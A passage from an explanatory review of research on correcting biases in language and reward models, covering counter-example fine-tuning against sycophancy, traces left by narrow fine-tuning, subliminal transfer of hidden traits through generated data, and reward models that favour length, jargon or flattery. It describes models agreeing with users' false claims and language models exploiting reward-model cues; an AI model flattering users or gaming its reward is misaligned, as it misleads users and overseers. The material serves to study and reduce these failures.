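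The amount of fine-tuning data also matters. For earrings, about 512 images were enough to make a network pretrained to recognise gender no more biased than one pretrained on something else. Eye bags, which are harder to see and were more strongly correlated with gender, took about 4,096. A sensible procedure is to begin with a moderate change to the data, measure the bias again, and add more counter-examples only if needed.

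### Why ordinary data go into the mix

Counter-examples to one bias tend to resemble each other. They may all be short sentences about occupations, or all contain a user with a wrong opinion. A model trained only on them can learn the shared theme along with the intended correction.

In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) examined this effect in 33 language models fine-tuned for narrow purposes, such as believing false facts about baking. They ran each model and its original version on 10,000 ordinary web texts and, for each of the first five tokens, averaged the difference between the two models' activations across the texts. This difference revealed the subject of the fine-tuning, even though the texts were unrelated to it. When they scaled up the difference and added it to the baking model's activations, the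 model answered a request for a joke with recipes.

An AI agent with access to these clues and five test prompts identified the general purpose of the fine-tuning in 91% of cases. An agent that could only talk to the models did so in 39% of cases, even with 50 prompts.

Minder and colleagues think this is a form of overfitting. If every training document is about baking, a model can improve its predictions by representing "baking" whatever the input. To test this, they took three fine-tuned models and replaced the part of the activations along the average difference with the original model's values. All three then predicted the fine-tuning documents less well, and two of them predicted ordinary web text better. The third, a Gemma model, had changed so much in fine-tuning that almost any replacement disturbed it.

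Mixing ordinary web text into the fine-tuning data removed most of the traces. With 40,000 fine-tuning documents, adding even 4,000 ordinary texts reduced the traces substantially. With 40,000 ordinary texts, the agent could on average name only the general topic at best, and with 80,000, adding the activation difference had almost no effect on what the models wrote. Training that covered many subjects, like the training of chat assistants, left few traces or none.

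None of the 33 models had undergone a bias correction, so applying the finding here is an inference, though the conditions are similar. A model trained only on sentences about female engineers and male nurses might bring up gender where it is irrelevant. Varying the subject and form of the counter-examples should help for the same reason that adding ordinary text does.

As Minder and colleagues added more ordinary text, the models learned the intended facts less firmly, and this effect was largest in Llama 3.2 1B. Ordinary text may also contain the stereotype that the counter-examples contradict. The right proportion will therefore differ between models and has to be chosen by measuring the bias.

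### Biases inherited from the generator

A generator trained on web data probably has some of the biases that its output is supposed to correct. *Understanding and Mitigating Bias Inheritance in LLM-based Data Augmentation on Downstream Tasks* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on a mixture of real professional biographies and biographies written by the same model. The synthetic biographies made up between 5% and 50% of the data. After fine-tuning, the model was better at identifying men's occupations and worse at identifying women's. It also recommended higher salaries for both, with a larger increase for men.

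Li and colleagues wrote prompts to produce six kinds of bias, so most of the generated text was deliberately biased. The results from a neutral prompt, which didn't mention gender, are more informative. Text from this prompt led to the largest disparities in hiring recommendations. When Li and colleagues trained the model over several rounds on data that was half neutral synthetic text, the salary gap between men and women widened further. Yet the model had written more biographies of women than of men in five of the six professions, so counting the examples in each group would not have revealed the problem.

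The effect can also reverse. In a larger experiment with GPT-4o-mini, the recommended salaries rose for women and fell for men. Li and colleagues suspect that the model's earlier fairness training caused this. They tried three countermeasures, including putting a warning label on synthetic text and masking words for social groups. Each worked for some tasks and failed for others.

A generator may also pass on traits that nobody can find in its text, an effect called *subliminal learning*. In the original experiment (Cloud et al., 2025), a model instructed to love owls wrote sequences of numbers. A copy of the same model trained on those numbers chose owls as its favourite animal 48 percentage points more often.

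In *You Didn't Have to Say It like That*, Gisler, He and Qiu (2026) ran a version much closer to making counter-examples. They instructed GPT-4.1 nano to love a particular animal and had it paraphrase sentences unrelated to animals. Another language model checked that the meaning had not changed. They then trained a second copy of GPT-4.1 nano on 10,000 of these paraphrases. Its preference for dolphins was 19 points higher than that of a copy trained on paraphrases from a model without the instruction. The difference was 11 points for eagles, between 2 and 3 points for wolves and elephants, and not statistically significant for owls.

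Even training on the dolphin-loving model's paraphrases of insults to dolphins raised the preference for dolphins by 18 points. If social biases behave the same way, a biased model could write good counter-examples and still strengthen the bias through its choice of words. Related traits may change too. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) found that training on output from a model with one favourite colour could also raise the preference for similar colours.

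There are good reasons to doubt that the effect is this general. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, repeated the number experiment on open models and found that the transfer depended heavily on the set-up. It was strongest at intermediate LoRA ranks and disappeared with full fine-tuning. It also depended on the system prompt, the standing instruction at the start of a conversation. In one case, a Qwen model mentioned wolves in 50% of its answers when the system prompt was the same as in training and in 13% when there was none, compared with 9% before training. Llama 3.1 showed no transfer.

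This is only partly reassuring for bias correction, because LoRA is commonly used for it and a deployed model may well keep the system prompt it was trained with. It is also unclear how far the explanation applies to Gisler and colleagues' results, because they used OpenAI's fine-tuning service and OpenAI doesn't publish how it works.

A more useful limit in practice is that the original effect did not carry over from one model family to another. The blog post *Subliminal Learning Across Models* (2025) did report transfer between families, such as a liking for New York or for Stalin, but the training text kept faint associations with its subject. Answers from the model that favoured New York, for example, kept recommending public transport. In all these experiments, the generator had an explicit instruction to favour something. No such experiment has yet shown that a generator's ordinary,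 unprompted biases survive in faithful counter-examples.

Reducing the risk takes little effort. The generator can come from a different family than the model being corrected, and it should be checked with the same bias test before use. Gisler and colleagues' comparison also suggests fine-tuning a second copy of the model, as a control, on the generator's rewrites of the original sentences without the swap. If the bias grows in that copy, the rewriting itself is a likely cause.

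## Fine-tuning a language model on counter-examples

Fine-tuning on counter-examples raises the probability of the right answer in prompts where the biased cue does not help find it. In language models, this method has the longest record with sycophancy. Forecasting is a useful second case because the right answer is a number, so we can measure how far a correction moved the model's answer and whether it overshot.

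### The original recipe against sycophancy

Wei, Huang and colleagues at Google DeepMind introduced the method in *Simple Synthetic Data Reduces Sycophancy in Large Language Models* (2023). They worked on Flan-PaLM, a family of Google models with 8 to 540 billion parameters that had already gone through instruction tuning (training to follow written requests). Instruction tuning had made sycophancy worse. The smallest model repeated the user's opinion 26% more often than the version without it.

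One test used 2,500 absurd sums, such as 1 + 1 = 956446. Every model except the smallest rejected nearly all of them when asked about the sums alone. When the prompt introduced the user as a professor of mathematics who agreed with the sum, the models tended to agree as well.

Wei and colleagues built their counter-examples in four steps.

1. A script takes an input and its label from one of 17 public datasets, for tasks such as sentiment analysis and paraphrase detection, and turns them into a true or a false claim. A true one is that "this movie is great" is positive sentiment, and the false version puts "is not" in place of "is".
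2. The script adds a user with a random name, age and university, who agrees or disagrees with the claim at random.
3. The prompt asks whether the model agrees, with the two options in random order. The target answer depends only on whether the claim is true.
4. A filter removes every claim that the model gets wrong when the prompt contains no opinion.

They started from 100,000 such examples, mixed those that passed the filter with ordinary instruction data at a ratio of five to one, and trained for 1,000 steps. Training took 20 minutes on 64 Google TPU chips for the smallest model and six hours on 512 chips for the largest.

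The random opinion in step 2 matters because it makes the user right half the time. A model that always agrees with the user, or always disagrees, gets only 50% of the answers right, so it has to judge the claim to do better. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) describes a model trained without this balance, on greatest common divisor problems in which the user's proposed answer was always correct and the model confirmed it. After training, the model confirmed wrong answers too.

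Wei and colleagues tested the fine-tuned models on questions without a correct answer, taken from surveys of language researchers and philosophers and from a political quiz. The models matched the user's view between 4.7% and 10.0% less often than before. Part of the correction therefore carried over to a new task, since the training data contained no questions of this kind. When the team deleted the user's biography from the test questions, the models' answers were much the same before and after training. The fine-tuning had therefore changed how the models responded to a user's opinion without changing their default answers on the topics.

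On the false sums, the three larger models scored close to 100% even when the prompt included the professor's endorsement, although they had not trained on arithmetic. A model that always disagreed would also score 100%, so this result is less conclusive than it looks. Wei and colleagues did not test true sums because, in early trials, the models could not reliably recognise them even without a user's opinion. The training data did not reward constant disagreement, so that explanation is unlikely but still possible.

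Both the amount of training and the mixture affected the outcome. Most of the improvement on sums came within 500 steps. On opinion questions, sycophancy fell for about 1,000 steps and then slowly rose again. For the larger models, a mixture with only 16% counter-examples was enough to change the answers on sums, but opinion questions needed a much higher share. Sycophancy on opinion questions was lowest with no instruction data, but the results on sums got worse without those data, so the five-to-one ratio is a compromise between the two tests.

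### Why the filter matters

After the same procedure, the 8-billion-parameter model agreed with every false sum. Wei and colleagues suspect that it was too small to distinguish true claims from false ones in its training data, which would have made the filter useless.

When a training claim is beyond a model's knowledge, the model cannot predict whether the target is "agree" or "disagree". It therefore cannot learn from such claims that truth matters more than the user's opinion, and may instead learn to answer at random whenever a user states an opinion. Flan-PaLM-62B behaved erratically on the sums when Wei and colleagues left these claims in the training data, and scored nearly 100% when they removed them.

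However, the filter also keeps claims that the model guessed correctly, and with two options, a guess is right half the time. If a model knows 80% of the claims and guesses the rest, 90% of the claims survive, and about one in nine of the survivors is a lucky guess. If it knows only 10%, then 55% survive, and more than four in five of those are lucky guesses. For a weak model, the filtered dataset is therefore nearly as bad as the unfiltered one. A stricter filter could test the model on each claim several times, with different wording and both option orders, and keep only the claims it gets right every time.

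The small model's failure did not show in the test on opinion questions, where the model matched the user's view 8.8% less often, one of the better results. A model that always answers "agree" will match a user who agrees or disagrees at random about half the time, so a model that has collapsed into giving one answer can look less sycophantic.

### Reruns on newer models

Two papers from 2026 used versions of this recipe as a baseline for their own methods, with very different results.

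The favourable study is *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning*, by Mytsyk, Zhang and Krishnamurthy (2026). Their own method is a form of reinforcement learning, in which a model produces answers and training makes the highly rewarded ones more likely. The reward requires no correct answers because it comes from the Bayesian Truth Serum, a survey scheme that pays respondents whose answer turns out to be more common than the respondents themselves predicted. For comparison, they fine-tuned SmolLM3-3B, a small open model, on 800 true-or-false questions, each with and without a statement by the user, with the correct answer as the target.

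In their main test, they asked the model each of 100 new questions twice, once with the user's statement and once without, and counted how often its answer changed. They ran the test with two system prompts. In the second, they also asked the model to predict what percentage of people would answer "true", a task the counter-examples had not covered.

| | Answer changes, before → after | Accuracy with the statement, before → after |
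|---|---|---|
| Ordinary prompt | 24% → 1% | 77% → 99% |
| Prompt that also asks for a prediction | 27% → 2% | 73% → 95% |

The Truth Serum method reduced the changes from 23% to 4% under the ordinary prompt and used over eighty times as much computation. With only 100 questions, the difference between 1% and 4% is three answers.

These figures probably overstate how well the counter-examples work. Mytsyk and colleagues' version does not filter for what the model knows, and the user's statement in their dataset always supports the wrong answer. A model could therefore get every question with a statement right by contradicting the user. The test questions follow the same pattern, so they would not reveal this shortcut. Including correct user statements in both the training and test sets would resolve this problem.

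Mytsyk and colleagues' second test set measures how long a model holds a position over five turns of pressure. It adapts an earlier benchmark, SYCON-Bench, and has three parts. In the debate part, the model only has to keep repeating its first answer. In the part on stereotypes, the right answer is "false" at every turn. A model that never varied its answer would do perfectly on both, and only the third part, on questions with a false premise, would reveal this. On average, SmolLM3-3B first gave way 0.8 turns later with the Truth Serum method. The counter-example recipe was not tested on this set, so the paper contains no evidence that a model trained with it withstands a user who keeps insisting.

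*A Few Bad Neurons* (O'Brien, Seto and colleagues, 2026) reports the less favourable rerun, though its own method tunes only selected neurons. The rerun followed Wei and colleagues more closely, with the filter and the instruction data, on two of Google's open models, Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. The first three rows below give the share of answers that matched the user's view on the opinion questions from Wei and colleagues. The remaining rows give scores on Syco-Bench, a set of tests in which a higher score means more sycophancy.

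| Test | 2B before | 2B after | 9B before | 9B after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language-research survey | 91.3% | 49.3% | 98.6% | 98.6% |
| Philosophy survey | 90.4% | 79.7% | 98.7% | 98.7% |
| Political quiz | 50.2% | 49.1% | 74.2% | 74.6% |
| Siding with the user over a friend | −0.28 | −1.82 | 1.21 | −0.89 |
| Mirroring the user's position | 4.39 | −0.36 | 4.25 | 5.22 |
| Accepting delusional statements | 2.90 | 3.52 | 3.00 | 3.55 |

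The smaller model improved most on the language-research survey, whose prompts closely resemble the training template. Wei and colleagues had seen the same pattern in their own models. Most of the sycophancy remained on the philosophy survey. Both models became more willing to accept delusional statements, and the smaller model favoured the friend over the user much more strongly than before. If the speaker's identity should have no effect, this is a new bias in the opposite direction.

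The larger model's results on the three surveys hardly changed. O'Brien and colleagues don't explain why, and they give few details of how they trained this baseline. The training may have been too short or too gentle, or the recipe may need retuning for each model. Either way, a developer can't assume that the recipe will work on a new model without measuring the result.

Another weakness of counting changed answers is that the count depends on both how far a user's claim moves the model and how firmly the model held its answer to begin with. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) examines this problem in 13 models from before and after post-training, the stage that turns a pretrained model into an assistant, and finds that post-training affects the initial firmness much more. Suppose a user's objection always lowers the probability of the right answer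 by 20 percentage points. A model that starts at 60% drops to 40% and changes its answer, while one that starts at 95% drops to 75% and keeps its answer. Fine-tuning on correct answers could raise a model from 60% to 95% and eliminate the visible changes without weakening the user's influence. Recording the probabilities, as Atwell and colleagues do, avoids the problem.

A model can also change its answers less often because it has stopped answering the question. When Mytsyk and colleagues trained a model with one variant of their reward, it collapsed into giving a single answer. Under one of the two prompts, its rate of changed answers fell by 24 points, but its accuracy fell by 25 points.

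### The model's own answers as targets

Wei and colleagues' method needs labelled data and a separate check of what the model knows. A later variant replaces both with the answer the model gives when the prompt doesn't try to influence it. Irpan, Turner and colleagues tested this variant at Google DeepMind on four open Gemma models and on Gemini 2.5 Flash, then one of the company's commercial models, in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (2025).

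The procedure, called *bias-augmented consistency training* (BCT), first has the model answer a plain question. A script then adds a sentence in which the user prefers a wrong option, and training teaches the model to give its original answer to the altered prompt. The target answers don't require knowledge the model lacks, since the model wrote them itself. BCT also includes questions the model gets wrong, which Wei and colleagues' filter removes, but it preserves those errors because it trains the model to be consistent rather than correct.

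Irpan and colleagues trained on three sets of reasoning and science questions and tested on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam. After BCT, all five models resisted wrong suggestions more often and were no less accurate on the unaltered exam. The same training with answers written by GPT-3.5 Turbo, an older and weaker model, gave worse results, though it reduced sycophancy equally well in the smallest model. Irpan and colleagues call such answers "stale", because a model that trains on them also picks up the older model's lower quality. Reusing a published set of counter-examples carries this risk.

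They also tried preference training, with the model's answer to the plain question as the preferred response and its answer to the altered prompt as the rejected one. This was extremely effective on the smallest model but was the worst of the methods on Gemini 2.5 Flash, another sign that results on small models may not carry over to large ones.

BCT does not eliminate every failure. *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation* (2026) includes an answer from a Qwen3-8B model trained with BCT. Given a prompt with a user's wrong suggestion about how inflation affects saving, the model argued that inflation leads households to save more, whereas the textbook answer is that it discourages saving. Like Irpan and colleagues' training set, this paper's contains only users who are wrong, so a model could do well partly by avoiding whatever option the user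 names. That shortcut is less useful with four options than in a true-or-false task, because ruling out the user's option still leaves three.

### OpenAI's training against sycophancy

In 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, because it had become sycophantic. In its announcement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company promised changes to the training and the system prompt. In a longer account of how it updates ChatGPT, OpenAI says that after pretraining it fine-tunes the model on ideal responses written by people or by existing models, then applies reinforcement learning with rewards from several sources. Counter-examples would fit naturally into the fine-tuning stage.

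OpenAI trained GPT-5, released in August 2025, to be less sycophantic. According to the *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the company scored the model's responses to conversations representative of real use for sycophancy, then used the score as a reward signal in training. On a fixed set of test conversations, the sycophancy score was 0.145 for GPT-4o, 0.052 for the fast version of GPT-5 and 0.040 for the version that reasons before it answers. In early tests on live traffic, the fast version gave sycophantic responses less often than GPT-4o, by 69% among free users and 75% among paying users.

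The live figures are valuable because they come from ordinary conversations, whereas the academic tests mostly use one short template. But they don't isolate the effect of the new reward, because GPT-5 differs from GPT-4o in many other ways and OpenAI published no version of GPT-5 trained without that reward. OpenAI also doesn't state in the card whether the reward and the test results use the same scoring method. If they do, the test partly measures how well the model learned to score highly under that method.

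A reward of this kind can target behaviour for which counter-examples are hard to write, such as excessive praise for a user's poem. However, it requires a grader that can recognise sycophancy, whereas a simple script can generate counter-examples about incorrect sums.

### Forecasting with a known right answer

Gao and colleagues gave Qwen3-32B a forecasting task in which the best possible answer follows from a formula. Each prompt contains 40 past values of an AR(1) ("first-order autoregressive") series, the kind described earlier, and the model must predict the next two values. Each value is ρ times the previous one plus random noise, here with a standard deviation of 20, so the rational forecasts are ρ and ρ² times the latest value. If the latest value is 50 and ρ is 0.6, the forecasts are 30 and 18. If ρ is 0, both are 0, and if ρ is 1, both are 50.

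Overreaction appears when the model revises a forecast. Suppose ρ is 0.6 and the previous value was 0, so the model's earlier forecast for the coming step was also 0. The latest value is then 50. A rational forecaster raises the forecast to 30 and is right on average. A model that raises it to 45 is 15 too high on average, so its average error (actual minus forecast) is −15 for a revision of 45, a ratio of −0.33. The overreaction coefficient is the slope of error on revision over many forecasts. For the original model, it was −0.362 at this value of ρ.

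They generated 128 series for each of six values of ρ and took about 40 forecasting rounds from each series, which gave the roughly 30,000 training examples. The target in each example was the rational forecast, not the next value in the series. Both have the same average, but the next value scatters around the forecast with a standard deviation of 20, so a model trained on it would need many more examples to average out the noise.

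Before fine-tuning, the coefficient ranged from −0.456 to −0.260, and an explicit warning in the prompt only brought it to between −0.438 and −0.150. After LoRA fine-tuning, it ranged from −0.073 (at ρ = 0) to −0.003 (at ρ = 0.8), and none of the six estimates differed significantly from zero. A little overreaction may remain, since all six estimates are still negative and the margin of error at ρ = 0 extends to about −0.17.

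The coefficient also misses part of the picture. Gao and colleagues report how widely the forecasts varied, and the formula gives the spread that rational forecasts would have. A series with noise of 20 has a standard deviation of 20/√(1 − ρ²), which the forecast multiplies by ρ or ρ². (At ρ = 1 the series has no fixed spread, so the table leaves it out.)

| ρ | One step: rational | Before | After | Two steps: rational | Before | After |
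|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0 | 0 | 18.9 | 4.0 | 0 | 21.2 | 12.1 |
| 0.2 | 4.1 | 21.1 | 6.1 | 0.8 | 21.7 | 11.8 |
| 0.4 | 8.7 | 21.3 | 9.5 | 3.5 | 23.0 | 12.2 |
| 0.6 | 15.0 | 24.9 | 14.8 | 9.0 | 25.6 | 16.0 |
| 0.8 | 26.7 | 34.5 | 25.9 | 21.3 | 35.2 | 26.5 |

The one-step forecasts became nearly ideal. The remaining spread of 4.0 at ρ = 0 is close to what a statistician would produce, because any estimate of ρ from 40 values will be slightly wrong. The two-step forecasts improved much less. At ρ = 0 their median was 10.1, although the rational forecast is always zero.

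The coefficient cannot show whether earlier forecasts were bad, because once the one-step forecast is right, its error is pure noise and unrelated to any of them. Someone who looked only at the coefficient would conclude that the model had learned to forecast these series rationally, when it had mainly learned to do so one step ahead.

The test series were new, but they had the same six values of ρ, the same average and the same amount of noise as the training series. The model may have learned to estimate ρ from the data, or only to recognise which of the six training types a series belongs to. Testing it on series with ρ = 0.5 or a negative ρ would help show which.

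### Correction or a new pattern in share prices

In the second experiment, Gao and colleagues showed the model twelve months of a company's share returns, without names or dates, and asked for the next month's return. They measured how much each past month affected the forecast. Before fine-tuning, the coefficient on the latest month was 0.394, so a return 10 percentage points higher in that month raised the forecast by 3.9 points. After fine-tuning, the coefficient was −0.120, so the same increase lowered the forecast by 1.2 points.

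The change of sign is consistent with the test period, when shares that had done well one month tended to do slightly worse the next, with a coefficient of −0.048. The original model's coefficient differed from that figure by 0.442 and the fine-tuned model's by 0.072, so fine-tuning removed about five sixths of the discrepancy. The forecasts also became somewhat informative. Before fine-tuning, higher forecasts went with slightly lower actual returns. Afterwards, a forecast one point higher went with an actual return 0.14 points higher. With well-scaled forecasts, the return would be a full point higher, and the fine-tuned model's forecasts still explained only about 0.1% of the variation in returns.

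But the fine-tuned model predicts reversals two and a half times as strong as those that occurred. Its training targets were the actual returns from 2001 to 2011, so it learned whatever pattern those years contained. Reversals may have been stronger then than in the test period, though the estimate of −0.048 has a margin of error of about 0.05 either way.

Fine-tuning also introduced an error that the original model didn't have. In the test period, the average actual return and the original model's average forecast were both 1.1% a month. The fine-tuned model's average forecast was 2.9%, which compounds to about 41% a year instead of 14%. The regression that measures extrapolation compares shares within the same month, so it can't detect an error that raises the forecasts for all of them.

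It is therefore fair to say that fine-tuning corrected the model's extrapolation, but its forecasts still depend on past returns. The model learned the opposite rule from one period of market history, and that rule will be wrong wherever recent winners keep winning. A simple check would be to give the fine-tuned model artificial return histories in which good months tend to follow good months. If it still forecasts reversals, it has replaced one fixed rule with another instead of learning to infer the pattern from the data it is given.

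## Correcting a reward model with rewritten answers

Developers train a reward model to score answers, using pairs in which a person or another model picked the better one. They then use its scores as the reward in reinforcement learning, which pushes the language model toward any answers the scores wrongly favor.

This training usually balances the reward against a penalty for moving away from the starting model. The best possible result under that trade-off is

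new probability of an answer ∝ old probability × exp(reward / β)

where β is the strength of the penalty. Suppose two answers are equally good and equally probable, but the reward model scores the longer one 0.5 higher. If β is 0.1, the longer answer ends up e⁵, or about 148, times as probable as the other. Real training stops short of this optimum, but a slight preference in the scores can still become a strong habit.

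A reward model's preference for longer answers often comes from its training data. *Patterning in Practice* (Wang, Donoway and Murfet, 2026) cites counts from open preference datasets in which the longer answer won 56–63% of the time. But scores can rise with length even without such an imbalance. In *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance*, Li, Cheng and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model on data whose rejected answers were longer on average, and its scores still had a correlation of 0.53 with length on a benchmark. Some of that correlation may reflect better content in the longer answers.

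### What a rewritten answer changes

The standard training loss for one pair is

loss = −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)), with σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᵗ)

where r is the reward. The loss is small when the chosen answer scores much higher than the rejected one.

Take a toy reward model, r = a × quality + b × length, with length in hundreds of words and both weights equal to 1. The chosen answer has quality 2 and the rejected answer has quality 1, and both are 100 words long. Now somebody pads the rejected answer to 300 words without improving it. One training step of size 0.1 has these effects:

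| Rejected answer | Chosen minus rejected | Loss | Change in a | Change in b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original, 100 words | 1 | 0.31 | +0.027 | 0 |
| Padded, 300 words | −1 | 1.31 | +0.073 | −0.146 |

Training on the original pair doesn't change the weight on length, because both answers are equally long. In the padded pair, the model scores the worse answer higher, and the training step that corrects this lowers the weight on length. The arithmetic is the same if b is the weight on flattery and the rewrite adds compliments.

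Training on the padded pair always lowers b. Even at b = 0, where the bias is gone, the next step would lower it by another 0.054. The model therefore learns to prefer short answers unless training stops in time or the dataset also includes pairs in which the preferred answer is longer and the extra length is useful.

### Five biases and their correction

Bharadwaj and colleagues applied this method to five biases: length, structure (mainly lists), jargon, sycophancy and vagueness. They tested four reward models with 2 to 27 billion parameters, all trained on the Skywork preference collection. For each bias, they had GPT-4o answer 100 questions and make test pairs using Reber and colleagues' double-rewrite method.

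Three people judged each pair, and their majority view was the standard for measuring skew and miscalibration, both defined earlier. Bharadwaj and colleagues judged the vagueness pairs themselves, because the questions required knowledge of language research. On average, the reward models disagreed with the majority on 39.4% of pairs. They were no more sycophantic than people, who preferred the sycophantic answer in about 50% of pairs. Three general language models acting as judges preferred it in about 75–85%.

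To make the counter-examples, they looked in the training data for pairs in which neither answer showed the bias. GPT-4o then added the bias to the rejected answer, and the chosen answer stayed as it was. They fine-tuned each reward model with LoRA on 500 to 1,000 such pairs per bias, and added 250 ordinary examples for structure and jargon. These are the changes in percentage points, with 95% intervals:

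| Bias | Skew | Miscalibration |
|---|---|---|
| Vagueness | −29.8 (−43.2 to −16.5) | −22.7 (−36.0 to −9.4) |
| Jargon | −25.8 (−39.1 to −12.5) | −17.0 (−31.1 to −2.9) |
| Length | −15.2 (−29.7 to −0.7) | −3.4 (−17.8 to 11.0) |
| Structure | −10.0 (−20.2 to 0.2) | +4.7 (−5.4 to 14.9) |
| Sycophancy | −7.9 (−22.8 to 6.9) | +3.8 (−11.0 to 18.7) |

The correction clearly worked for vagueness and jargon. For length, the reward models chose the longer answer less often, but their agreement with people barely improved. Together, these changes imply that, per 100 pairs, about nine choices changed to agree with people and about six changed to disagree. The correction weakened the models' general preference for longer answers without making them much better at identifying when length is useful.

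Structure and sycophancy probably show the overshoot that the toy example predicts. The models were already about as skewed as people on structure and less skewed than people on sycophancy, so there was nothing to correct. The increases in miscalibration are within the margin of error, but the results still suggest comparing a reward model with people before making counter-examples.

The training pairs may also contain a shortcut, like the "looks synthetic" shortcut in images. GPT-4o rewrote every rejected answer and none of the chosen ones, so a reward model could learn to give lower scores to answers in GPT-4o's style. This can't easily explain the improvements, because GPT-4o wrote both answers in each test pair, but it could distort scores elsewhere. Having GPT-4o rewrite the chosen answers too, without adding the bias, would reduce this risk.

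Bharadwaj and colleagues also corrected three biases at once, using 500 pairs for each:

| Bias | Skew before | Skew after | Human skew |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 60.1% | 45.2% | 33.7% |
| Jargon | 47.5% | about 23% | 20.9% |
| Vagueness | about 61% | 38.5% | not given |

Joint training reduced miscalibration by 3.6 points for length, 15.1 for jargon and 17.9 for vagueness. The score on RewardBench, a general test of whether a reward model picks the better answer, fell by about 0.9%. Joint training was nearly as effective as separate training for length and jargon, and somewhat less effective for vagueness, which had half as many examples as before. It left out structure and sycophancy, the two biases for which separate training had not helped.

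### Whether the pressure moves to another cue

All of these tests use fixed sets of answers, but a language model in training writes new ones, and training reinforces those that score well. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) argue that a correction can therefore pass every test on fixed answers and still fail in training. Cues such as length, confidence and flattery tend to occur together, and a reward model usually relies on several of them. If a developer removes the reward for one, the language model can still raise its score by exploiting the others.

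They prove that no score computed on a fixed test set can rule this out in general, even if the evaluator knows the true quality of every answer. The proof uses a reward model that adds up length, confidence and quality with equal weight, and a correction that removes length. In this set-up, training with the corrected reward model instead of the original changes the results by

change in confidence = −(correlation of length and confidence) / β

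change in quality = −(correlation of length and quality) / β

These correlations are among the starting model's answers, not the test answers. The same reward model with the same test scores can therefore improve one language model and harm another. Removing the reward for length raises quality if the starting model's longer answers tend to be worse, and lowers it if they tend to be better.

The definition of substitution is broader than the name suggests, because it counts any change in another cue, including a decrease. In the proof's example of harmful substitution, length and confidence are positively correlated, so confidence falls. The proof also works with a negative correlation, which gives the more worrying case in which confidence rises and quality falls.

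The result also depends on testing with answers from a source other than the starting model. If the answers came from that model, an evaluator could estimate the effect of training by giving high-scoring answers more weight. This estimate becomes unreliable if training changes the model a lot.

To demonstrate the problem, Lamparth and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct with a strong open reward model and subtracted 0, 4 or 8 points per 100 tokens of answer. They repeated each run with four random seeds. Between no penalty and the largest one:

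- the average answer shrank from 204 to 170 tokens;
- the model's average stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84;
- accuracy on TriviaQA, a set of open factual questions, fell from 56% to 41%;
- accuracy on the multiple-choice exam MMLU did not change.

Confidence also became less predictive of whether an answer was right. Training without the penalty had none of these effects, so the penalty caused them.

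It is less clear that pressure moved from length to confidence. Hedges take up words, so a model that has to be brief may drop them even if confidence doesn't affect the reward. The penalty was also a fixed amount, not an estimate of how much the reward model overvalued length, so accuracy may have fallen because the penalty overcorrected. Sycophancy didn't change significantly, although one might have expected it to rise. In a separate analysis of 14,375 answers to people whom Reddit users had judged to be in the wrong, Lamparth and colleagues found that answers endorsing the person were about 125 characters shorter than the others.

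They also retested two published corrections on five reward models by having each model pick the best of several answers. One correction, by Huang and colleagues, fits a smooth curve of reward against length and subtracts it. On the AlpacaEval questions, it reduced the average size of the correlation between reward and length from 0.316 to 0.037. But that figure pools answers to different questions, and a reward model has to choose between answers to the same question. Within questions, four of the five models preferred shorter answers after the correction, and in three of them this preference was stronger than the original one. In one case, accuracy on a set of maths problems fell by 3.6 points. A correction can therefore score well on a test and still fail, though this failure concerned length itself, and the retest did not measure other cues.

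Results from Li and colleagues suggest that the type of correction matters. They trained a reward model together with a small classifier that predicts, from the reward model's internal features, which of two answers is longer, and they penalized the reward model when the classifier was right. They then trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with several rewards. Its average accuracy over nine benchmarks was 62.8% before this training, 61.4% after training with a simple length penalty, and 66.2% after training with their corrected reward model. Its answers to a set of difficult user requests were also shorter, at 679 tokens instead of 754. So a length correction can persist through reinforcement learning without a general loss of ability. These tests did not cover confidence or flattery, so some substitution could still have occurred.

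### Correcting several biases at once

Correcting several biases together seems like the natural answer to this objection, since it closes several routes at once. Bharadwaj and colleagues' joint experiment doesn't show whether this works, because they didn't train a language model with the corrected reward models, and confidence was not among their five biases.

Li and colleagues come closer. They added the phrase "Yes, you are right." to 40% of the training examples, more often to the chosen answer than to the rejected one, and then corrected for length, sycophancy, or both. The hard pairs in the table come from the RM-Bench benchmark, and in these pairs the wrong answer is longer or more heavily formatted than the right one.

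| Correction | Correlation of reward with length | Accuracy on hard pairs | Accuracy when the worse answer has the phrase |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.481 | 39.9% | 82.6% |
| Length | 0.424 | 44.3% | — |
| Sycophancy | — | — | 88.6% |
| Both | 0.445 | 46.9% | 84.4% |

The joint correction improved on no correction in every case, but it reduced each bias less than the correction aimed at that bias alone. The empty cell in the length row would best show whether correcting one bias makes the reward model rely more on another. An accuracy below 82.6% there would mean that correcting length had made the model more sycophantic. One fixed phrase is also much easier to correct for than real flattery, and this experiment again tested only the reward model.

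Joint correction therefore reduces the known biases but doesn't answer the objection, because the language model can still exploit a cue that nobody listed. Lamparth and colleagues recommend training a language model briefly with the original reward model and again with the corrected one, or having each reward model pick from many answers, and then comparing the results for accuracy, length, confidence and sycophancy. They advise doing this with at least two different starting models. This check still covers only the cues that somebody measures. Among 30 published works on such corrections, they found none that reported enough to show that one bias had been removed without changing another.

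### Finding the biases automatically

A better list of cues would help with both the correction and the check. In *RewardExplainer*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) train a language model to propose reasons why a reward model scored one answer above another. They test each proposal by adding the behaviour it names to the lower-scoring answer and removing it from the higher-scoring one. A proposal succeeds if the first score rises and the second falls, and further training makes the explainer favour proposals that succeed. For one reward model, the best explainer's proposals succeeded 48% of the time, compared with 36% for GPT-4o.

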